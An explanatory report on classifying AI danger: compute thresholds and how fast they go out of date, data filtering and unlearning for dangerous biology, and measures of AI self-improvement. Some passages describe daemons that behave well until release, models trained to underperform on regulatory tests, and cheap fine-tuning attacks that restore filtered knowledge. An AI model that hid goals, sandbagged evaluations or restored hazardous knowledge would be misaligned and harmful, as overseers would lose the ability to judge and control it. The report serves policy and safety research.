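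Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Their limits on training range from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁷ FLOP in Aguirre's plan, a factor of 1,000. Andrea Miotti helped write both the MAGIC proposal, which has a limit of 10²⁴, and a 2025 plan with a limit of 10²⁷. These limits are judgements about how much risk to accept, and no experiment has shown that danger begins at any of them.

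### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, sets two conditions for a training threshold to work. Advanced models must need large clusters that somebody can monitor, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. The second condition becomes harder to meet every year because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation.

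If the computing power needed for an ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that first took *C*₀ FLOP takes *C*₀ / *r*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. The table applies this formula to an ability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 2.8 × 10²³ |
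| 16-fold | 10 months | 3.9 × 10²² |

The EU adopted its 10²⁵ threshold in June 2024. Even at the slowest rate, by October 2026 a developer could have matched a 10²⁵ model of that time with less than a tenth of the computation. The draft treaty's ban starts at 10²⁴, and training below 10²² is unsupervised. The computation needed to match a model at the ban's threshold would fall to the unsupervised level in about four years at the 3-fold rate, but in only 20 months at the 16-fold rate. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient.

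The 3-fold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts this rate to 2.83-fold a year. Ho and colleagues used data from 2012 to 2023 and studied only pre-training, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Other estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fall between 3-fold and 4-fold.

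The six-fold figure is the top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and close to the best guess of 6.3-fold in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a forecaster's review of the evidence. The 16-fold figure is the low end of an estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the training that follows pre-training. The high end is 60-fold a year, at which a tenfold fall would take less than seven months. A commenter on a copy of the post on the forum LessWrong thought 16-fold to 26-fold was reasonable for the fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, but too high as a measure of better algorithms.

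These estimates rest on few models, and small choices in the analysis change them a great deal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a researcher who found a fivefold saving between two models released a month apart, and carelessly assumed it continued every month, could estimate an improvement of 5¹² a year, or about 240 million-fold. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, concludes that the computing requirement falls several-fold a year and possibly 10-fold or more. It adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

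It also matters who benefits from the savings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that many of the measured gains depend on scale, so a new method saves much more computing power in a huge training run than in a small one. If so, a small group working under a threshold would catch up more slowly than the table implies. Epoch AI raises the possibility that most of the progress comes from better data, which is less reassuring because a group that obtained a good dataset could gain much of the benefit without discovering anything.

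Some researchers would define the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A regulator could then write the rule once, for instance as 10²⁵ FLOP at 2023 efficiency. But the adjustment requires an agreed rate of algorithmic progress. After two years, assuming 3-fold rather than 16-fold progress a year would change the threshold by a factor of 28.

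Lowering a threshold also makes it harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of its size. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling equipment looks like ordinary air conditioning from outside. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10²⁴ operations in about four months, although real training runs reach only part of that speed. Developers may also learn to spread a run across many small sites, which would weaken the first condition in *The Closing Window*.

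### Ability without a larger training run

A developer can also add ability in ways that the usual estimate of training compute misses. One is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B generates 2 trillion tokens of training text for a model with 8 billion parameters. By the formula, training the small model takes about 10²³ FLOP. Generating the text takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because each token needs only the two operations per parameter used to run the model.

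The EU's rule counts the computing power used to generate synthetic data, so the total would be about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below 10²⁵. Dalrymple would add the large model's own training, bringing the total to about 4 × 10²⁵. His count better reflects where the small model's ability came from, but it is harder to check, because anyone can download an open model and generate text privately, and the finished dataset may have no record of its source. The small model would probably also be weaker than the large one, so counting the large model's training could put the small one in too high a class.

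Reinforcement learning after pre-training has done more to weaken the link between training compute and capability. The model attempts many problems, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, because OpenAI put more effort into this later stage. GPT-5 still did better on most tests, so a scheme that ranked models only by training compute would have put the two in the wrong order. The reversal may have been temporary, since Epoch expected GPT-6 to need more compute again, but a legal class has to be right for each model, including those that depart from the long-run trend.

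Techniques applied after pre-training can substantially improve a model with little additional compute. The Institute for Law & AI cites evidence that current techniques can improve capabilities as much as a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Outsiders can retrain an open model cheaply, so it may become more dangerous after a regulator has classed it.

The developer or user can also use more computing power for inference, for instance by having the model attempt a problem hundreds of times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustrative case in which an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length. The training compute would then be far below both the EU and American thresholds. Ansari found that the EU's rule, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's non-statutory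 approach contain no obligation tied to inference.

With heavier inference, unlike with distillation, the user pays for the extra computation every time. Someone planning a single expensive attack might accept that, but it would be a bigger obstacle to millions of small frauds.

Compute thresholds can also miss dangerous narrow models. MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules, generated tens of thousands of toxic candidates, including known chemical weapons agents, in under six hours after researchers set it to look for toxicity instead of avoiding it. Models like this need so little training compute that a general threshold low enough to catch them would also catch many harmless programs.

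### Computation as a first filter

Google made a broader objection in October 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* argued that compute thresholds don't account for what a model produces. Google gave the example of two models trained with the same amount of compute. One developer checks the data carefully, tests the model for safety and keeps evaluating it after release, while the other does none of this. The two models would fall in the same class despite very different risks. Google wanted regulators to test models' performance instead, as is done with crash tests for cars.

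This argument is convincing against using compute as the final measure of risk, but much weaker against using it to decide which models to examine, because an authority has to look at both developers to learn which one did the testing. Google also acknowledged that suitable tests were not yet well established, and it wanted the details settled through voluntary codes. Crash tests for cars, by contrast, are well established, and their details are not left to voluntary codes.

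The Institute for Law & AI proposes using compute as a first filter, then running capability evaluations, which correspond more closely to danger, on models that exceed the threshold. Evaluations make a poor first step because they are expensive, lack common standards and give reliable results only after training. A developer could also train a model to underperform on a test that would trigger regulation. Estimating compute costs almost nothing, and the developer can do it early enough to improve its security before training begins.

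When a compute threshold is used to choose which models to evaluate, missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one. The harmless model gets an unnecessary evaluation, but nobody may look at the dangerous one again. This is a reason to set the threshold below the level that causes concern. If later techniques can improve a model as much as a 30-fold increase in compute would, a regulator worried about abilities that normally take 10²⁶ FLOP would need to start checking models at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A lower threshold means more models to check, and regulators with few evaluators may not be able to keep up.

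Even with a low compute threshold, regulators need another way to cover models that fall below it. In the EU, the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. It can also change the threshold. Both powers help only if officials learn about a dangerous model in time, and they are least likely to be watching models trained with little compute.

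*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that can go wrong. It instead defines frontier AI by performance no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. That definition keeps up with progress automatically, but it would be seriously flawed as a danger class, because a model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safe when better models overtake it.

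### Limiting the speed of a running system

The Institute for Law & AI compares an amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled. A cap on training computation is then like a limit on total distance, and a cap on inference rate is like a speed limit. The appendixes to Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* define inference rate as the computation used to produce the next output divided by the time between outputs.

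A cap on training computation applies once, before the model exists, and needs no further monitoring if everyone obeys it, but it does not restrain a model that is already in use. A cap on the rate of computation applies for as long as the system runs. It could restrain a small model that reaches high ability through heavy inference, but only if the model has to work quickly, because a user could run the same model at a tenth of the speed for ten times as long and get the same amount of reasoning.

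A rate cap is therefore best suited to dangers that depend on speed or numbers, such as an attack on thousands of computers at once. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is high even for those. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations to generate a token, two for each of the 37 billion parameters it uses. In theory, the limit would allow about 1.35 billion tokens a second, enough for 13 million copies each writing 100 tokens a second. Real hardware would manage fewer, but a million copies could still be legal. As models become more efficient, the same limit will allow more copies or more capable ones, so it goes out of date much as a training threshold does.

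Inference is also harder to monitor than training. A large training run involves one identifiable customer who rents thousands of chips for weeks, while an inference service handles a constant stream of small requests, many from other programs. Checking those requests raises privacy problems that checking a training run does not. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that 15 already had a commercial technical basis, assuming the company cooperates. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

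## Does limiting what a system is taught make it safer?

People who want to limit a system's knowledge usually have one of two dangers in mind. Some think broad knowledge is dangerous in itself, because a system that understands many parts of the world can do things its developers never considered. The Future of Life Institute's tiers reflect this view by using generality as a trigger. Others worry about particular subjects, such as pathogens, hacking or the system's own design. A rule against breadth would favour narrow systems, including one that knows only about viruses, whereas banning dangerous subjects would exclude that system but allow one that knows almost everything else.

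### Classes based on a system's data

Vanessa Kosoy's classes come closest to rating a system by what it learns. She ranks systems by their "attack vectors", the routes by which something could go wrong. Many of these involve a "daemon", an unintended goal-seeking process that arises inside a system as it learns and may behave well until it has a chance to do harm. She describes four main classes:

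- Class II systems only ever receive synthetic data that has nothing to do with the real world. A program that learns Go by playing against itself is in this class.
- Class III systems receive the same kind of data in use as in training, and choose from only a few answers. An example is a program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs.
- Class IV systems are not agents, but they either face new kinds of data after training or can give a great many different answers. Language models are in this class.
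- Class V systems are agents, such as a program that trades shares.

A daemon in a class III system cannot detect when training has ended, because the photographs look the same before and after release. In class IV, a change in the data can show that the system has been released, so the daemon can wait until then to cause harm. If the system has many possible answers, the daemon can also give a harmful one so rarely that it probably never appears in training.

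Kosoy later added two lower classes because even a class II system might infer its own source code from its past actions and then work out something about the physical universe. Class I systems don't allow this attack, for instance because their design is too simple to reveal much. Class 0 is for systems that explicitly rule out even more remote possibilities.

A system's potential class counts every attack that its type of design allows, while its effective class counts only those that the developers have not prevented. Kosoy describes alignment as the problem of building systems with a potential class of IV or V and an effective class of 0 or, failing that, I or II. The effective class can also be higher than the potential class. For example, a bug might let real data into a Go program, or a system might learn something about the real world from a video game whose rules were inspired by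 it.

The scheme gives good reason to restrict training data at the bottom of the scale. A program that has seen only Go boards knows nothing about people or computer networks, so it has little knowledge to use in planning. Above class II, the subject of the data no longer affects the rating. A language model trained on recipes is in class IV, as is one trained on virology papers. The classes are also of little use for judging the risk of misuse, since someone could use the virology model to do harm without any daemon being involved.

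### Breadth before human-level ability

Karl von Wendt's *Where are the red lines for AI?* (2022), an essay on what a law against dangerous AI should prohibit, argues that AI becomes dangerous before it can match people at most tasks. AI is already superhuman in many narrow areas. By the time it matched people at general problem-solving, it would far exceed them in memory, speed and access to data. A law that applied only once AI reached human-level ability would therefore come too late.

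Von Wendt lists seven properties that could make a system more dangerous:

- Broadness: the system works in more domains, so it has more chances to behave in unforeseen ways.
- Complexity: its behaviour is harder to predict, for instance because it has more parameters.
- Opaqueness: people find it harder to understand how it works.
- World model: it knows more about the world, and knows it more precisely, which helps it plan.
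- Strategic awareness: it recognises that it is part of its surroundings and that its own survival affects its plans.
- Instability: it keeps changing after training, for instance by improving itself.
- Computing power: it can do more, and can act before people have time to correct it.

He doesn't set thresholds for them, and he calls for research into how much each one matters. His main example also supports restricting particular subjects more than it supports restricting breadth. He imagines an AI that manipulates people into a nuclear war. The danger comes from its superhuman skill at strategy and persuasion, and it may be unable to recognise an image. A commenter on the essay described the opposite case, a system that can do most of what people can do but is no threat to humanity because it only imitates what a skilled person would do next. If both cases are possible, breadth is at most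 a warning sign.

### Rules for particular subjects

The revoked Executive Order 14110 set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as the strings of letters that describe proteins. That threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general one.

Even so, it would have missed some capable models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes protein models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on about 315 billion tokens. By the usual formula, training the largest took about 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3.15 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 6% of the special threshold. That model could still predict, with moderate accuracy, how mutations affect viral proteins.

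A regulator could instead restrict the data. In *4 Levels of AI safety regulation*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, suggests banning training on data that teaches hacking or the creation of bioweapons. It is hard to decide which data that covers, because a paper on how a virus enters cells can help both a vaccine developer and an attacker. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026) propose sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much each type is likely to add to a model's dangerous abilities. Whoever holds the most dangerous data could then restrict it before any developer trains on it.

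Regulators would also need to know what data developers had used to train their models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries in which developers would report the amount, type and origin of a model's training data before deployment. Outsiders currently learn little about this data. Stella Biderman, who helped run the filtering experiment described next, complained about AI companies' secrecy in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). OpenAI had disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of an open-weight model, but gave few details.

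### Removing a subject before training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of this idea on a language model. A team from the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They tried to keep the models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon.

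The filter searched every document for 6,178 terms found mostly in papers on that kind of biology. The "strong" version removed any document with at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The "weak" version did the same in the main stage, but in a shorter final stage it passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

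The team then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions on dual-use biology used as a proxy for knowledge of real weapons. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. Random guessing would score about 25% on either version.

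| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dangerous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, a test of 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing, and the weak filter left general knowledge almost unchanged. The multiple-choice scores are less reassuring, although the answer options may still have contained clues. The models were also small, each trained with about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what Llama 3.1 405B needed.

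*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported a smaller effect from an experiment at Anthropic in the same month. The researchers used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's score on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed only a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

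Leaks occur partly because a model can learn from fragments. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but a few contained French phrases, from which the model learned some basic French. Rathi and Radford therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

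The researchers measured the effect of filtering by how much computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. An unfiltered model matched their largest filtered model with less than a 7,000th of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, it needed about a 30th. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size in this study, as it did for Maiwald and colleagues. That is encouraging for the much larger models that companies sell, but nobody has published a comparable experiment at that scale.

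### How long the ignorance lasts

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, a technique called unlearning. This is much cheaper than retraining from scratch, but it is hard to remove only the harmful knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that harmful and harmless tasks share vocabulary and reasoning inside a model, so changes aimed at one can damage the other. Unlearning is also easy to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues cite many studies in which at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning restored what a model had supposedly forgotten.

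Filtering lasted longer in their own tests. They fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about dangerous biology, over 10,000 steps, and found them more than ten times as resistant as models protected after training. Those protections included circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not teach the filtered models any dangerous biology.

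Filtering had a smaller advantage over unlearning in one of Rathi and Radford's comparisons. An attacker with their largest model needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token filtering as to undo unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many to undo document filtering. They used a smaller model, a different subject and a different unlearning method, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But a regulator should not assume every filter is ten times as durable as unlearning.

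Making the protection ten times as durable may not be enough. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the long attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing time. But O'Brien and colleagues argue that the attacker's main expense would be good data, since the dangerous-biology dataset they used belongs to a project that cost more than $200,000.

Withholding dangerous data from training mostly fails as a safeguard for protein models, because the relevant sequences are already public. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models.

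Filtering can be combined with training that makes a model worse at predicting the filtered text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the main training data and added this kind of training between ordinary training steps. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many tokens to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to a $100 attack, the price would rise to about $2,000, which a serious group could still afford.

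A danger class could therefore give more credit for filtering when the developer keeps the weights private, because an attacker would have to steal them or use whatever fine-tuning the developer offers. Once anyone can download the model, its effective class, in Kosoy's terms, has to include the knowledge that a small amount of retraining would restore. Kyle O'Brien, lead author on *Deep Ignorance*, takes a similar view in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. He calls filtering insufficient on its own for open models and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution.

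### Looking things up and working them out

A model that never learned a fact may still be able to use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of the right paper. Their models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking blocked this, which suggests combining it with filtering, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

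O'Brien and colleagues answer that if a search engine can find the information, a person could find it without the model. This is reasonable for a single fact, but weaker for a project that needs hundreds of papers, because a capable model could find, compare and explain them much faster than a novice could. It also does little to address loss of control, where no person needs to do the searching. Von Wendt compares an AI with dynamite, which is dangerous even when nobody is holding a match to it. By that reasoning, assessors should rate a filtered model as if it already had a search engine.

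A model can also infer some of what its developers left out. Maiwald and colleagues took a model trained without viral proteins and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in other proteins. Its predictions for viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model, and 33% on a separate set of viral tests. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead, so filtering still had an effect.

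Knowledge of AI itself may be the hardest kind to remove. Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, filtering out research papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or sabotage their work. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which require no special knowledge. If they are right, a filter might hide a particular way of disabling a monitor but do less to prevent a tendency to deceive. A company that wants a system to do AI research also has to let it learn about AI.

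### Dangerous specialists

Limiting breadth does not make a system safer if it specializes in a dangerous subject. MegaSyn, a drug-design program, was very narrow, yet it generated chemical weapons agents. Developers of such systems have to leave the dangerous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and those of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins.

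Filtering can be selective in these models. As Maiwald and colleagues increased model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved as quickly as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins. On viral proteins, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones.

That average hides large differences between viruses. Nearly all of the clear damage was to predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions about the influenza family hardly changed. This type of model is relatively poor at predicting viral mutations, so it may have had little ability to lose on influenza. Still, a regulator who looked only at the average could credit the filter with protection against influenza that it did not provide.

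When the researchers removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models mostly lost ability on those families and kept it on the rest. A model therefore seems to need examples from a family to become good at it, which gives some support to the data controls that Bloomfield and colleagues propose. Restricting sequences that are already public would be difficult, but a government could still control newly created data.

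### What a general system loses

Filtering lowers scores on broad tests only slightly, and the losses fall mainly on neighbouring subjects. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did the most harm to ordinary chemistry and biology, and Rathi and Radford's medical filter slightly reduced their models' knowledge of biology. The blocked terms in *Deep Ignorance* include "bioinformatics", "coronaviruses" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so the strong filter could have removed a page for transplant patients that mentioned coronaviruses. A hospital would notice that loss even if scores on a test of 57 subjects barely changed.

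Some researchers would keep the knowledge and control who can use it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small removable module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the rest of the network learns from only some of them or, in the strictest setting, none. The developer can then delete the module from the public version and keep it for a vetted laboratory. In their main test, a single model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language could run in 16 versions, depending on which modules were kept.

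Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering and held up against fine-tuning much better than unlearning did. However, the fine-tuning attack used only about 0.5 million tokens, while the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as many. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which tested a related method by removing knowledge of Spanish or biology, predicts that such models could still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt.

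*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to reveal hazardous knowledge only after a marker and to refuse otherwise. The operator's software inserts the marker, and the model still refuses if a user types it into a prompt. This could keep the model useful to trusted customers, but it would not protect an open model, because anyone who runs the weights can insert the marker.

All these methods assume that developers can separate dangerous knowledge from the rest. Anthropic warns that some of it may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Hacking is a likely example, because a model that knows enough to repair software already knows much of what it needs to attack it. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted the text of cybersecurity papers, which doesn't show whether a model without the module could still break into a computer.

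## How can the capacity for self-improvement be measured?

Since a system that helps with AI research has to know about AI, a danger class for self-improvement has to depend on what the system can do with that knowledge. The term covers three abilities that people often confuse:

- A system can change itself while it runs. A delivery robot might rewrite its own route-planning program overnight and use the new version in the morning.
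- A system can improve the software around it. A coding assistant might write itself a better search tool while its trained network stays the same.
- A system can do the research behind its successor. An assistant might run experiments that show how to train a better model. The assistant doesn't improve, but the next one does.

These abilities differ in when people can check the result. A developer can test a new tool before adopting it and a new model before using it, but a self-modifying robot may be running a different program a day after an inspector approves it.

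### The older picture

In the late 2010s the researcher Alexey Turchin divided self-improvement into six levels. Early writers on superintelligence had mostly imagined a single system changing itself. Past some threshold, each improvement would help it find the next, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Turchin argued that this comparison was too simple.

| Level | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
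| Hardware | Spreading to more computers or using specialised chips | New chips take at least a month to make and require money and factories |
| Learning | Reading books, running experiments, playing against copies of itself | Training takes a great deal of computation, and real experiments take time |
| Code | Speeding up existing programs or redesigning its own core | Compilers that optimise their own code gain about 20% and then stop; a rewritten core may crash |
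| Goals | Replacing one subgoal with another | A mistake could leave the system pursuing the wrong goal |
| Resources | Earning money or hiring programmers | The system depends on other people or machines |
| Number of AIs | Running copies that work together like a research institute | Each extra copy adds less, and copies may come into conflict |

Turchin expected returns to diminish within each level, but gains at different levels to multiply. For example, a threefold gain from hardware and a twofold gain from code would together make the system six times as capable. He estimated that the total gain could reach 2 × 10³⁰ or more, but that figure is the product of many guesses and is not useful for setting a class.

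His account of testing is more useful. A programmer has to play more than 10,000 games between two versions of a chess program to be confident that the new one is 1% better. More complex systems also have more ways to fail, so testing could take longer with every round of improvement.

Turchin also thought that dangerous self-improvement might begin in a system that was very good at writing code and poor at most other things. A scheme that relied on generality would put such a system in too low a class.

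He suggested treating an AI and the people who build it as one self-improving unit, whose pace of improvement depends partly on how fast people think. This is the closest match to the leading AI companies in 2026. Their models generally keep the same weights while customers use them, so they change themselves very little as they run. But the companies use their models to write software and research the next models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, by Anthropic's count, its model Claude writes about 80% of the company's new code.

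People still direct this work. OpenAI wrote that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today" in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for self-improvement:

- At High, the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then have strong security controls in place.
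- At Critical, the model can fully automate AI research. Either of two signs is enough. One is an AI agent that is better than any human research scientist. The other is an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in a fifth of the time that it took in 2024, at a pace that lasts for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

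OpenAI used to combine self-improvement with autonomous action and self-copying in one category. It separated them in 2025 because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in research is a danger of its own and needs different tests.

The duties at High are lighter for self-improvement than for hacking. A model that reaches High for hacking also needs safeguards against misuse and, before large-scale use inside OpenAI, against its own misaligned behaviour. Leaving out the misalignment safeguards for self-improvement is odd, since a company does its automated research internally. A separate provision partly makes up for this by calling for a report on misalignment safeguards if a High model can also carry out long sequences of actions by itself.

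These definitions may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). But by August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Other developers have chosen a lower multiple. Anthropic has used a twofold acceleration, according to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on an online forum. In the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, one threshold applied if AI progress sped up substantially, for instance to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Another applied if AI could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

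According to the critique, OpenAI's fivefold threshold would take effect too late. If research ran at five times its 2024 pace for seven months before anyone declared the threshold crossed, the company would have made 35 months of progress at the 2024 pace. At twice the 2024 pace, the same delay would allow 14 months of progress. OpenAI could act earlier if it recognised a superhuman research agent, but this is difficult because the examiners would be judging work better than their own.

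The same critique finds the threshold too vague to measure. OpenAI doesn't precisely define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or say how long "several months" is. This is a serious problem by OpenAI's own standards, because its framework tracks a danger only if tests can follow it closely. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold. In its published safety report for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside evaluator had examined.

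### Time horizons

*When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts the possible indicators into three groups: measures of broad ability, tests of AI research skills, and signs from inside AI companies. The best-known broad measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people, and METR fits a curve to the results:

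*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *P* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The horizon *h* is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1 and the horizon is 4 hours, the model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The horizon refers to how long a task takes a person. A model with a 4-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 4 hours, though it may take only minutes on each.

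METR measured a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). In 2026, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long.

Suppose the longest tasks in a test take people 16 hours and β is again 1. The formula then gives a model that completes eight out of ten of them a horizon of 64 hours. One more success, which could be luck, more than doubles the horizon, to 144 hours.

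As an alternative to OpenAI's threshold, the forum critique proposes halting development when an independent body judges that a model's horizon has passed two months. This would be hard to apply, because two months is about 330 working hours, roughly 20 times the longest horizon that METR can measure reliably. An independent judge would be an improvement, but it would first need many tasks that take skilled people weeks or months, and it would have to pay people to do them.

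A long horizon on software tasks may also be weak evidence of research ability. A model can make training code run faster, a task Anthropic has used as a test, because it can time the code to see whether each change helped, but it can't judge this way whether a research question was worth asking.

### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic has tried to measure automation directly. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most here:

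- At AL3, AI collaborates. It can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI leads. It can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use without human involvement.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most specific tier. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from IT之家, a Chinese technology news site.

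By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The index counts a task as led by AI only once it reaches AL4, up from AL3. If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across it. The rise therefore doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as capable in six months.

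The result of any such index also depends on how its makers divide the work into tasks. Suppose AI leads nine one-hour tasks and a person leads one nine-hour task, such as deciding which model design to pursue. AI would then lead 90% of the tasks but only half of the hours of work.

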